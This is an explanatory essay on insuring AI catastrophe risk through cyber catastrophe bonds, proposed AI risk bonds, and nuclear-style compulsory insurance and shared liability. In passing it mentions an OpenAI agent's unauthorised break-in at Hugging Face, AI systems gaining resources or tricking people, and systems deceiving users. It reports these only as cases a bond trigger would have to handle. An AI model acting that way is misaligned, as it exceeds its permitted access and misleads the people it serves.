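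The first two bonds would have paid out if certain services in certain US cloud regions (clusters of data centres) had stayed down for more than 24 hours. The 2026 bond covers Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud in major cloud regions in the US and the EU. It sorts the regions into three tiers, each with its own payout formula, according to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026).

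Investors bought the 2026 bond for 93 cents on the dollar and receive no interest. If no qualifying outage occurs, they get the full dollar in April 2027, a return of about 7.5%. Artemis' *Cumulus Re (Series 2026-1)* gives no expected loss for this private sale, so a multiple can't be calculated.

Parametrix, a New York company that monitors cloud services, models the risk and acts as calculation agent. By March 2025 it had records of more than 2,600 past outages, and it gave bondholders a live display of the regions they were insuring (Insurance Journal's *Hannover Re Renews Cloud Outage Catastrophe Bond, Structured by Parametrix* (2025)). So a private company can build an independent source of measurements for a technology risk, although Parametrix, unlike the US National Hurricane Center, earns money from the bonds it assesses. Outages are also easier to observe from outside than many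 failures at an AI developer would be.

### CrowdStrike and the cloud outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. At the time, about $589m of catastrophe bonds covered cyber losses. Artemis' *CrowdStrike outage* found no change in their prices, but dealers had drawn up their price lists on the afternoon of the outage, perhaps too early to judge its effect.

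Investors were unsure what they had insured. In a quick poll of Artemis' readers, 55% thought there might be a threat to the bonds but wanted more information, and 22% saw no threat. Some investors had assumed that only a deliberate attack could cost them money, but many cyber policies also cover accidents. With an indemnity trigger, investors must wait for claims to come in and for insurers to interpret differently worded policies.

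The CrowdStrike outage caused no losses for investors in Beazley's cyber catastrophe bonds. Analysts at the bank Berenberg put Beazley's loss at $80m to $120m, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Beazley cyber bond ‘likely’ safe from CrowdStrike loss* (2024), and the bonds covered only losses above $500m. The loss would have had to be at least four times as large to reach investors. For insurers as a whole, the modelling company CyberCube estimated losses of $400m to $1.5bn (Insurance Age's *Cyber outage insured losses estimated at up to $1.5bn*). The outage was an easier test than an attack would be, because CrowdStrike caused the failure and quickly supplied the fix.

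On 20 October 2025, two automated systems at AWS tried to update the same data at once, causing an outage that affected more than 70,000 organisations. Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages* cites an estimate of $38m to $581m in insured losses. The disruption lasted 15 to 16 hours, while most cyber policies start to pay after 8 to 12, according to CyberCube figures in Jain (2025). Insurers therefore faced claims from an outage too short to reach the 24-hour threshold in the earlier Cumulus Re bonds.

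Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025) reported that Parametrix said the outage was not a catastrophic event. Nine days later, a mistaken configuration change caused a widespread outage at Microsoft. Cumulus Re paid nothing for either outage because Hannover Re had bought cover for something more severe, much as Jamaica had bought cover for a more severe storm than Hurricane Beryl. Still, an outage's length is only a rough guide to the damage it causes. A ten-hour outage in a busy region on a working day could do more damage than a 25-hour outage in a quiet region, but only the longer one would count toward a payout.

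AI models that are good at hacking could make such events more common. The investment manager Man Group argues that existing cyber bonds should withstand models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, because the bonds have high attachment points and mostly count each event separately (Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*). The argument is persuasive if separate attacks become more common, since a hundred attacks costing Beazley $10m each would trigger no payout from PoleStar Re. It is weaker if an AI model finds one flaw in software that thousands of customers use. It also does not apply to Chubb's latest bond, which adds up a year's losses.

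### When rare events dominate the average

Cyber losses may be heavy-tailed, which means that rare, enormous events account for much of the average. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Combination of traditional and parametric insurance*, describe such losses with the formula

P(Y > t) = l(t) / t^(1/γ).

The left side is the chance that the loss Y exceeds an amount t. The term l(t) changes very slowly as t grows. The tail index γ is larger when extreme losses are more likely, and if it is above 1, the expected loss is infinite.

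In the borderline case, γ is 1 and l(t) is constant, so the chance of exceeding a given loss halves whenever the size of the loss doubles. If there is a 1% chance each year of a loss above $1bn, covering the part of a loss between $1bn and $2bn costs about $7m a year on average. Covering the part between $2bn and $4bn also costs about $7m, because that band is twice as wide but half as likely to be needed. Every further doubling adds another $7m, so no premium is high enough for unlimited cover.

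PoleStar Re's figures are not far from implying an infinite average loss. The modelled chance of a loss above $1bn is 42% of the chance of one above $500m. If that ratio were 50% and stayed there each time the loss doubled, the average would be infinite. Policy limits cap Beazley's losses, but not the victims'.

Insurers usually respond by capping what they will pay. Lopez and Nkameni propose ordinary insurance up to a threshold s, with a parametric payout for anything larger:

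- If early measurements predict a loss of no more than s, the insurer pays the actual loss, Y.
- If they predict a larger loss, the insurer pays s × φ(W), where W stands for the measurements and φ is a formula fixed in advance.

If s is $100m, a company that lost $60m would normally receive $60m. If the length of an outage and the number of crashed machines indicated a loss above $100m, the formula might give a multiple of 1.5, and the company would receive $150m without an assessment, whether it had lost $160m or $900m. The insurer can price this cover because the average payout is finite even when the average loss is infinite.

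Lopez and Nkameni define the best formula as the one that covers the largest share of the loss, after a penalty for a high premium. They tested the method on simulated losses and US tornado data, and found that the combined contract did better than ordinary insurance with a cap. But the method needs past cases in which both the measurements and the losses are known. They acknowledge that such records are scarce for new risks. There are none for AI catastrophes. The company that lost $900m would also still bear $750m itself.

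### Whether the price reaches the firms that cause the loss

Beazley pays for PoleStar Re and can pass the cost on to the businesses that buy its policies. CrowdStrike and Amazon pay none of it, although their own testing and engineering largely determine whether the systems of thousands of Beazley's customers fail at once. An insurer that has paid claims can sue the company at fault to recover the money, but that liability applies only after the event.

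Insurance might still improve customers' security, but the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that it has done little to improve it. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) disagree in *AI Governance through Markets*, which treats cyber insurance as a model for AI. They argue that insurers encourage better defences by charging careful firms less and refusing to cover the most careless. Pain likewise says that insurers' checks on applicants encourage investment in security.

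The CrowdStrike failure supports both sides. Damini Mago of the modelling company Moody's RMS pointed out that some insurers require customers to have the type of software CrowdStrike sells, which detects attacks on individual computers. So insurers influence what their customers install. But when many customers meet the requirement with the same product, one mistake by its supplier can affect them all, even though each may be safer from ordinary attacks. Catastrophe bonds cover this kind of shared failure, which a customer's own precautions do little to prevent.

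Other features of the market weaken the incentive further. Cyber insurance is voluntary, and many firms go without it. Insurers also pass about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, by Pain's estimate, along with the corresponding losses. An insurer that keeps only half the risk gains less from inspecting its customers, unless the reinsurer charges it less for doing so.

If the insurers of the example AI developer's customers had bonds like Beazley's, the $2bn precaution would save money for those insurers but not for the developer. If the developer sold such bonds itself at PoleStar Re's multiple of 6.8, it would need to sell about $51bn of them for the precaution to pay for itself. That is more than 40 times the value of all tradable cyber bonds at the end of 2025.

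## Proposed catastrophe bonds for AI developers

Cyber catastrophe bonds protect insurers, so the company whose mistake causes a loss pays nothing for them. Two proposals from 2026 would have AI developers sponsor bonds themselves, so that a developer would have to pay investors a higher return if they thought it careless. Leung, Zhang and colleagues found in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) that no market in such bonds had formed by June 2026. The case for these bonds rests on theory and the prices of other bonds.

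### A return tied to a safety index

Reti and Weil (2026) argue in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* that ordinary insurers cannot cover extreme AI accidents. Insurers have no long record of losses to help them set a price, and one disaster could cost more than any single insurer owns. Bond investors could take the risk instead, with a separate company holding their money as collateral. Regulators could refuse a licence to any developer without a minimum amount of these bonds.

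The bonds would pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge that rises and falls with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of the developer's safety practices that would work like a credit rating. An industry group or standards body could compile the index from the work of organisations that already test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would have to publish risk measurements and admit outside auditors.

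The surcharge would rise at the next rating if a developer dropped a precaution, unlike the price of Jamaica's hurricane bonds, which is fixed. But the index needs a rule for turning a score into a percentage. Hurricane modellers can check such rules against decades of storms, but there has been no AI catastrophe, so nobody can check how much a good security score lowers the chance of one.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose supplying some of the missing data through an exercise like the one the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires insurers to estimate the losses. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane explodes over data centres in Virginia while malware hits a large cloud provider. Carpenter and her colleagues note that the terrorism programme costs only $4m to $7m a year. Similar estimates for AI disasters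 would help a regulator decide how large a bond should be. They would help less with its price, which also depends on how likely the disaster is, because insurers would estimate only the losses.

Reti has a commercial interest in the proposal. The profile page *Daniel Reti* in the magazine AI Frontiers describes Reti as co-founder and chief executive of Exona Lab, a start-up that works on measuring AI risk. A bond market would create demand for such measurements. The proposal's least supported claim is also that a credible index is within reach.

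### How much the first bonds could cover

The AI Frontiers article includes a rough estimate of the market's initial size. If five leading developers each paid $10m a year, investors would receive $50m. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year and calculate the yearly payment as

expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss) = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

Payments of $50m a year support about $357m of collateral at an annual rate of 14%, and $500m at 10%. Reti and Weil give the range as $350m to $500m and treat it as a minimum. They think the market could grow to $3bn to $5bn within years if regulators required the bonds and investors came to trust them.

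Reti and Weil's "risk multiple" differs from the one investors use. Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year* divides the whole return for bearing risk by the expected loss, while Reti and Weil multiply the expected loss by their figure and then add the expected loss. Their range of 4 to 6 is therefore 5 to 7 in market terms, close to the 5.1 to 8.5 on Beazley's latest cyber bonds. If the market multiple were 4 to 6, developers would pay 8% to 12%, and $50m would support $417m to $625m.

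That difference matters less than the uncertainty about the 2%, which is a guess. The resulting payments are at least plausible for a new kind of risk, since early cyber bonds had coupon rates of 9.5% to 13.25%, according to AXA IM Alts' *More diverse ILS landscape not necessarily more diversified portfolios*.

### What would release the money

Reti and Weil consider three triggers and expect the market to find out which works best:

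| Trigger | What releases the money | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | A court orders the developer to pay damages | Follows legal responsibility | Slow |
| Measured event | For example, an AI system gains access to more than a set amount of resources | Fast | May not match the harm |
| Industry-wide losses | Losses attributed to AI across all developers pass a set total | No dispute over which developer is at fault | Each developer gains less from its own care |

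They also suggest a combination, in which a measured event would move the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability would release it. Victims would still have to wait for the court. The collateral already sits in a separate company, so the main benefit of escrow would be stopping investors from getting it back if the bond matured during the case.

A commenter on AI Frontiers called the discussion of triggers "a little hand wavy" and listed cases that a contract would have to settle. An AI system might control money in an account in a person's name. It might trick someone into helping it, or work with systems from other developers. A person might use an AI system to obtain a biological weapon, then release it without the system's help. Industry-wide losses are no easier to define, because someone still has to decide which losses count as AI losses.

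The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face shows how using a measured event as a trigger could go wrong. A bond triggered by unauthorised access might have paid out in full, although the known damage was slight. An investor would not want to lose $500m over such an incident. But if the contract also required heavy damage, someone would have to assess it, and payment would be much slower.

Leung and colleagues consider bonds that would protect insurers when many customers rely on the same faulty AI model. Unlike a hurricane, a bad model update affects every customer at once and has no obvious scale of severity. They discuss triggers such as an outage, the withdrawal of a model version or a set level of claims, but warn that an outage or withdrawal may not match insured losses. They say this mismatch, known as basis risk, is why no AI catastrophe bonds exist. Of six ways to cover such failures,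 they expect bonds to arrive fifth, before a government guarantee.

Tomei and colleagues favour catastrophe bonds for AI but acknowledge the danger that a trigger will miss actual losses. Outages are probably the easiest AI failure to insure this way, since Parametrix already measures them for Hannover Re. But a bond with an outage trigger would pay nothing if a model stayed online and its operation caused the damage.

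### Letting developers write the trigger

In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose that each developer define the event that triggers its bond before selling the bond, and that investors decide what return to demand. They address what they call rogue behavior in today's systems, in which a system departs from its stated objectives or safety policies and causes harm or seriously misleads people. In one of their examples, Google's Gemini wrongly identified a Brazilian man as the owner of a betting site, and a court ordered Google to pay about $4,000. They would leave the trigger to developers because, they argue, no regulator or scholar can list every such failure in advance when developers themselves cannot foresee them all.

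Their mathematical model shows how investors might set that return. Z is the impact of the AI system, and negative values mean harm. If Z falls to a threshold τ or below, the money goes to victims and investors lose all of it. Investors believe that Z has a mean of μ, and s measures how widely they think it could vary. The model uses a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, which makes the chance of a payout

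p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

An investor with one dollar can also buy a safe asset and receive r. The bond returns R if there is no payout, and nothing if there is. Investors dislike risk, and the model values an amount w at 1 − e^(−aw), where a larger a means a stronger dislike. Competition moves R to the level at which the bond and the safe asset are equally attractive:

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

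Papyshev and colleagues prove that a developer pays investors a lower return (R) if they expect its system to do more good or less harm on average (a higher μ). They also prove that, as long as τ is below μ, a developer pays less if investors find its system more predictable (a lower s). If τ were above μ, investors would expect a disaster in the average case, and greater certainty would raise the return they demand. The paper sets that case aside because people would probably ban or boycott such a system.

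Some invented numbers show the size of these effects. They assume that the safe asset pays 4% and that a is 1.

| Case | μ | s | τ | Chance of a payout | Return above the safe asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | −30 | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Better average impact | 14 | 10 | −30 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| More predictable system | 10 | 8 | −30 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Trigger that needs greater harm | 10 | 10 | −50 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

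The developer saves most by choosing a trigger that requires greater harm, but this does not make the system safer. The size of the saving depends on assuming a logistic distribution, under which extreme harm is very rare. If AI losses are heavy-tailed, as cyber losses may be, the saving would be smaller.

Papyshev and colleagues reply that the market would discourage bad triggers, because investors would demand a higher return if a trigger were too narrow or too vague. They are probably right about vague triggers, since investors want to know when they could lose their money. But a narrow trigger makes a loss less likely, so in their own equation it lowers the return. This fits Olga Jonas's criticism of the pandemic bonds, that investors wanted triggers that were unlikely to be met. Victims would want a broader trigger, but they have no part in the sale. A regulator would probably have to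 set a minimum standard, which would reduce the freedom that the proposal gives developers.

### Whether investors' beliefs would follow the real risk

In this model, the return depends only on investors' beliefs about μ and s. A developer could therefore save as much by persuading investors that its system is safe as by making it safer. The bond rewards care only if investors can tell whether a system is actually safer, and Papyshev and colleagues say that even the developer does not know the true probabilities.

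Under the proposal, auditors would assess μ and s and give each bond a standard rating, so investors would not need to understand AI. Yet Papyshev and colleagues say that auditors cannot predict unpredictable events, and can only certify that a developer manages risk by the best current methods. Such a certificate would help investors avoid the most careless firms, but they could not use it to work out whether the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% or 0.5%.

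Settling the question from experience would take a long time. Suppose ten developers with the same rating operate for ten years without a catastrophe. The probability of this is 37% if each has a 1% yearly risk and 61% if each has a 0.5% yearly risk. The record would be only weak evidence for the lower figure, and by then the developers' systems would have changed many times.

Auditors would also have a conflict of interest if developers paid them. Papyshev and colleagues propose that a neutral body assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool, so that developers could not choose a lenient one. Auditors could not sell consulting to the same developer or take fees that depended on a successful bond sale. An oversight board would review a random sample of their reports.

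These sensible rules would remove much of the incentive to rate clients too favorably, but they would not correct an error that all the auditors shared. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later failed, partly because issuers paid them and partly because their models underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time. Auditors who all used the same safety tests could make a similar mistake about AI.

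Disclosure may also lower the return less reliably than the second proposition implies. In the model, a developer that explains its system better reduces s while μ stays the same. But a developer that published evidence of its system deceiving users would reduce s and also lower investors' estimate of the system's average impact, so the return could rise. Developers would then have a reason to publish good results and keep bad ones private unless the auditors had access to both.

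### What the example developer would pay

Suppose the example developer sells $500m of bonds that pay out in full if it causes the $500bn of harm. Suppose also that investors can verify the precaution and that Reti and Weil's formula applies with a risk multiple of 5.

| Yearly figures | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a payout | 1% | 0.5% |
| Return to investors | 1% + 5 × 1% = 6% | 0.5% + 5 × 0.5% = 3% |
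| Payment on $500m | $30m | $15m |

The precaution costs $2bn and saves the developer $15m a year in payments to investors. Adding the $250m it saves in expected liability brings the total to $265m, still far less than the precaution costs. The collateral covers 0.1% of the possible harm. Investors charge six times the expected loss, so the developer pays them $30m a year, which is 0.6% of society's expected annual loss of $5bn.

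Even this is generous, since Reti and Weil expect $350m to $500m from five developers together. Under their formula, halving the risk halves the payment, so a developer that pays $10m a year can save only $5m. For the same reduction in risk to provide the missing $1.75bn of incentive, the example developer would have to be paying $3.5bn a year on about $58bn of bonds. That is close to the size of the whole catastrophe-bond market.

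Real prices also fall more slowly as risk falls than the formula implies. The safest class of Beazley's latest bond has an expected loss 60% below that of the riskiest class, but its risk margin is only a third lower. At that rate, the example developer's precaution would save about $7m on $500m of bonds, and the developer would need about $123bn of bonds to make up the incentive. The comparison is rough, because Beazley's classes cover different parts of the same loss, but a precaution still does not reduce what investors charge for tying up their money.

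### Moral hazard in smaller accidents

Reti and Weil expect developers to want the bonds partly as protection against large legal claims, which raises the problem of moral hazard. In the $500bn catastrophe, the bond barely changes the developer's incentive, because the developer loses its $50bn whether or not the victims receive another $500m.

A bond affects the developer's incentives more when an accident would cost $500m. Without a bond, a 2% yearly chance of such an accident costs the developer $10m a year in expected damages, and halving the risk saves $5m. With a bond that covers the damages, the developer instead pays investors $60m a year, at a multiple of 5. Halving the risk would then save the developer $30m if the bond's rating reflected the improvement, which is a stronger incentive than liability provided. If the rating did not change, the developer would save nothing.

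A regulator could limit the damage from a bad rating by making the developer pay the first part of any loss, or by sending the bond money to victims on top of what the developer owes. Either rule would make the bonds less attractive to developers, so it would work better with mandatory bonds than with voluntary ones.

### Losses in a market crash

An AI catastrophe, unlike a hurricane, would probably push down share prices. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) attribute about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch to the top AI-related companies. They warn that a catastrophic AI failure could make markets fall sharply. Investors would then lose money on their bonds and shares at the same time, as they did during Covid-19.

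Reti and Weil accept this and suggest that investors could buy the bonds while betting against technology shares. The bet would pay if an AI disaster wiped out the bonds. But the bet would lose money while the shares kept rising, so investors would want a higher return on the bonds to cover the cost. Hedge funds might accept that trade. A pension fund that wants investments unrelated to its shares would have less reason to buy AI bonds than hurricane bonds.

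A higher return does not necessarily weaken the incentive, because under the formula it makes each dollar of bonds more sensitive to the risk. But it reduces the protection for victims, because the developer can afford fewer bonds. With $30m a year to spend, a developer could issue $500m of bonds at a 6% return but only $300m at 10%.

### Catastrophes in which investors would not be repaid

Another reader on AI Frontiers objected that the catastrophes people fear most would leave "no courts, no measurement, no industry." Investors also have almost no reason to demand a higher return for the risk of those catastrophes, because if humanity dies out, they gain nothing from having held a safe asset instead of an AI bond.

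Let q be the yearly chance of such a catastrophe and p the chance of a smaller disaster that triggers the bond. The safe asset pays r with probability 1 − q, and the bond pays R with probability 1 − p − q. An investor who cares only about the average result will buy the bond if

R ≥ r(1 − q) / (1 − p − q).

If p is 1%, the bond has to return about 1.01% more than the safe asset when q is zero, and about 1.02% more when q is also 1%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction therefore adds about 0.01 percentage points to the required return. Papyshev and colleagues do not face this problem in their model, because its safe asset pays r however bad Z becomes. They also say they are not trying to address existential risk.

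Reti and Weil claim that their bonds would make extinction-level disasters less likely, which could happen if precautions against smaller disasters also worked against larger ones. Better security, for example, might stop thieves from stealing a model, whether they wanted it for an ordinary cyberattack or for something far worse. But the bonds would give developers no reason to pay for a precaution that mattered only in the worst case. This may be a large omission, because Weil says in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation.

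### What a failed sale would mean

Reti and Weil think that even a bond that failed to sell would be useful, because investors' refusal to buy at plausible prices might mean that the risk of an AI catastrophe was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because they could not understand the trigger or did not want more exposure to a fall in AI shares. Sales can also stop for reasons unrelated to the risk. Evans, for example, attributed the lack of new tradable cyber bonds in the first eight months of 2026 to wider conditions in the insurance and reinsurance markets.

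Investors might also stay away because the developer knows much more than they do. If a developer were unusually keen to sell bonds, investors might suspect that it had seen worrying test results. Trout and colleagues say this gap limits what bond prices can reveal, and conclude that bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits. Weil is one of the many listed authors of that work, which says that not all of them endorse every claim. The work also notes that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, because fully collateralised cover is expensive.

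Regulators would learn more from comparing the prices of several developers' bonds than from one failed sale. If two developers offered bonds of the same size with the same trigger in the same week, and investors demanded a return of 8% from one and 14% from the other, general market conditions could not explain the gap. Regulators could then ask what investors had noticed. This comparison requires a common trigger, which is another reason not to let each developer write its own.

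## Nuclear power: compulsory insurance, shared liability and reserve funds

The proposed AI bonds depend on finding willing investors, while nuclear power in the United States relies more on legal requirements. Operators must buy insurance, promise to help pay for accidents at one another's plants, and save for the cost of dismantling their own. The insurance rules date from 1957 and the savings rules from 1988. Several proposals for AI resemble these rules.

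### Who pays for a nuclear accident

In the 1950s utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which private insurers would not provide on their own. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made insurance compulsory and capped what the industry could owe for one accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, gives the current amounts in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*:

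| Source of money | Most it can pay | When operators pay |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | $500m per site | Every year, before any accident |
| Retrospective premiums from 95 reactors | About $15bn | After an accident |
| Surcharge of 5% on those premiums | About $0.75bn | After an accident, if a court finds that claims may exceed the rest |
| Further relief | Whatever Congress decides | Never |

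The compulsory insurance comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. A site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1m for it in 2025, or 0.22% of the $500m cover. That cover is a limit for the whole life of the site, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, so claims from one accident leave less for the next. Under the Act, whose text appears on OpenJurist, the amount depends on how much cover private insurers will sell. An accident could cost far more. Trout finds that, after inflation, the maximum has barely grown since 1957.

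Once claims pass $500m, operators owe a retrospective premium. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that all large reactors share the cost equally, so the owner of the reactor that failed owes no more per reactor than anyone else. The maximum is about $158m per reactor, and federal regulations (eCFR, *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*) limit the payment to $24.7m per reactor in any one year. The industry could therefore supply only about $2.3bn a year, so collecting the full $15bn would take seven yearly payments.

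Operators pay only the insurance premiums before an accident. Each year they must also show that they could pay the retrospective premium. They can use a surety bond or money in escrow, but a certified financial statement is enough if it shows that the company could produce the cash within three months. Nearly all of the industry's $16.3bn is therefore a promise to pay. If an operator defaults, the NRC can pay in its place, take a claim on its property and suspend its licence. Those powers would help if one company refused to pay, but they would help less if an accident led regulators to close every reactor, as nearly happened in Japan after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. All the operators would then lose income just as their payments fell due.

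After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers almost immediately advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71m, less than the $140m the insurers had available, so other operators owed nothing. The last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

### Saving to dismantle the plant

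Operators must also pay into decommissioning funds, which cover the removal of radioactive material after a plant closes. These funds are true reserves, because operators set the money aside before it is needed. According to *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (Kock, 2026), the NRC uses a formula to set a minimum amount for each type of reactor, and operators adjust it every year for the cost of labour, energy and waste burial. An operator can instead use its own estimate for the site if it is higher. The minimum is meant to cover most, but not necessarily all, of the cost.

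Under rules described by the NRC (2002), the operator must keep the money in an outside trust in the United States, separate from its own accounts. Before decommissioning starts, an operator can withdraw 3%, and it must file a plan with the NRC to use another 20%, according to *Assessment of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* (Nuehring, 2025), a review for the NRC's inspector general.

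At the end of 2024 the funds held about $84bn for 94 operating reactors and $11.5bn for 23 reactors in decommissioning. The total is almost six times what the whole industry could owe after an accident. NRC staff found no shortfalls in their latest review. In 2015 they found three, all at Exelon reactors in Illinois, and the funds for those reactors later met the minimum (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2018)).

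"No shortfall" does not mean that every fund already holds enough money. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report Table 2* lists several closed reactors whose funds are smaller than the remaining cost:

| Closed reactor | Fund | Remaining cost | What is expected to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1 | $3.1m | $27.5m | A $35m guarantee from DTE Energy |
| Peach Bottom 1 | $179m | $259m | Charges on electricity customers |
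| Three Mile Island 1 | $633m | $892m | Investment returns before the work ends in 2081 |

The NRC lets operators of closed reactors assume returns of up to 2% a year above inflation. At that rate, the fund for Three Mile Island 1, which was not the reactor that melted down, would make up its shortfall in about 18 years if the owner spent none of it in the meantime.

The estimates have often been too low. Nuehring reviewed 62 yearly reports and found that operators had spent more than planned in 49 of them, with no explanation in 11 of those. Inspectors also found four cases in which the company dismantling a plant had spent money from its fund on other things. These cases totaled only $266,000, but more may have gone unnoticed. The status reports that operators file while a plant is running list the amount withdrawn but not what it was spent on, and the NRC rarely uses its option to make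 spot checks.

Even so, the funds have built up large sums for a cost that companies might otherwise have left to taxpayers. This was possible because every plant eventually closes, usually after decades of earning money, and engineers can estimate the bill reasonably well. An AI catastrophe has no expected date and may never happen. Suppose the example developer saved $5bn a year, equal to the expected loss it imposes on society. Without investment returns, it would need 70 years to add $350bn to its existing $50bn, at which point the $2bn precaution would be worth taking. At a 1% risk each year, the catastrophe would have about an even chance of happening first.

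A regulator could instead require the developer to put part of its $50bn in a trust straight away. Victims could be more certain of receiving that money, because the developer could not spend it or move it out of reach during a lawsuit. But the developer would have no more to lose than before, so its incentive to take care would not change.

### What insurers and inspectors did for safety

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premiums of sites it finds riskier. Trout reports that its ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with the industry's own safety index. He also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. An official report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more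 accurate. The insurers did impressively well with so few past losses to go on, although by 1981 their premiums may already have reflected Three Mile Island.

But the insurers had not prevented that accident, and the retrospective premiums that Congress added in 1975 had not led operators to check on one another. One likely reason is that each owner had little at stake in the others' reactors. With 95 reactors now in the pool, a company with one reactor would pay about 1% of the shared cost of an accident elsewhere.

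After the Three Mile Island accident, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and circulates good practice. They also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. The NRC now requires at least $1.06bn of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up each site after an accident, and only NEIL sells it. NEIL covers only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums, so a bad inspection can cost an operator money every year. INPO also gave the NRC damaging information about one plant owner, which led to the removal of the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer.

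Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself, and takes it as evidence that mutuals control risk better than insurers owned by outside shareholders. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance, because the accident also brought stricter regulation and public hostility, which threatened every operator's business. Federal inspectors could also still close a plant that ignored INPO.

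Shared reputation also gave operators a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. An association of AI developers might be just as eager to hide a bad test result.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the Price-Anderson cap a subsidy, because operators pay nothing for harm above $16.3bn. For illustration, if a reactor had a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident costing $200bn, the expected harm above the cap would be about $1.8m a year, more than the $1.1m average premium for a site with one reactor. The NRC says the cap helped to encourage private investment.

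A defender of the Act could reply that bankruptcy would limit what an operator paid in any case, and that victims can collect more from the pool than from most single companies. This is a good defence of how the Act compensates victims, but a weaker answer to the concern that it makes operators less careful. An operator with $10bn could lose all of it to victims without the Act, but with it owes them at most about $166m per reactor beyond its insurance.

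The operator still has a strong financial reason to avoid a meltdown, because it would lose the reactor and have to clean up the site. At the end of 2024, the reactor that melted down at Three Mile Island still needed an estimated $843m of work, nearly 12 times what insurers had paid for claims and litigation. An AI developer might not suffer a comparable loss, because a model that had caused a disaster would still run, and the developer could keep selling it unless customers or regulators stopped it. A similar liability cap for AI would therefore remove more of the developer's financial reason to prevent a disaster.

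### Compulsory cover for AI catastrophes

Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance but did not fund this research, proposes compulsory insurance for only the few developers of the most advanced models. It would cover only named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Each developer would need perhaps $2bn or more of cover from an insurer with a high credit rating, and the policy could not exclude those catastrophes. A broader rule with limits of about $100m would mostly produce policies for small, frequent accidents, which customers and existing insurers already help to control.

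Trout would also bar pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Otherwise, Google or Microsoft could meet the requirement by moving money within the company, and no outsider would examine its safety practices.

Few ordinary insurers would offer this cover. The insurers Trout spoke to might sell a few hundred million dollars of it, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit, but he expects the market to fail for limits much above $500m. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL. If they refused, the government could make insurers create a joint pool, which would probably charge more than a mutual. A mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. As the only insurer of these risks, it could also fund safety research without rivals benefiting for free.

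At a premium of 6% to 10% of the cover, a $2bn policy would cost the example developer $120m to $200m a year. Even if the insurer halved the premium in return for the precaution, the developer would save at most $100m. Liability already provides a $250m incentive, so the total would be at most $350m, far below the precaution's $2bn cost.

The insurer could also refuse cover to a developer that did not take the precaution, and since cover would be compulsory, the developer would have to comply or stop work. But the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected claims by only $10m a year, and a mutual run by AI developers would be unlikely to vote to make a member spend $2bn for that saving. It might do so if members expected one company's disaster to turn the public against all of them, as Trout thinks an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would. The case for a mutual therefore depends more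 on protecting the industry's reputation than on the size of the policy.

Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. If developers are liable only for negligence, an insurer that covers the whole industry could therefore keep claims down by keeping the industry's usual safety standard low. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability.

### Making rivals pay for one another

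*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a rule closer to the retrospective premiums. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest. The rule is modeled on the state guaranty associations that pay claims when an insurer fails.

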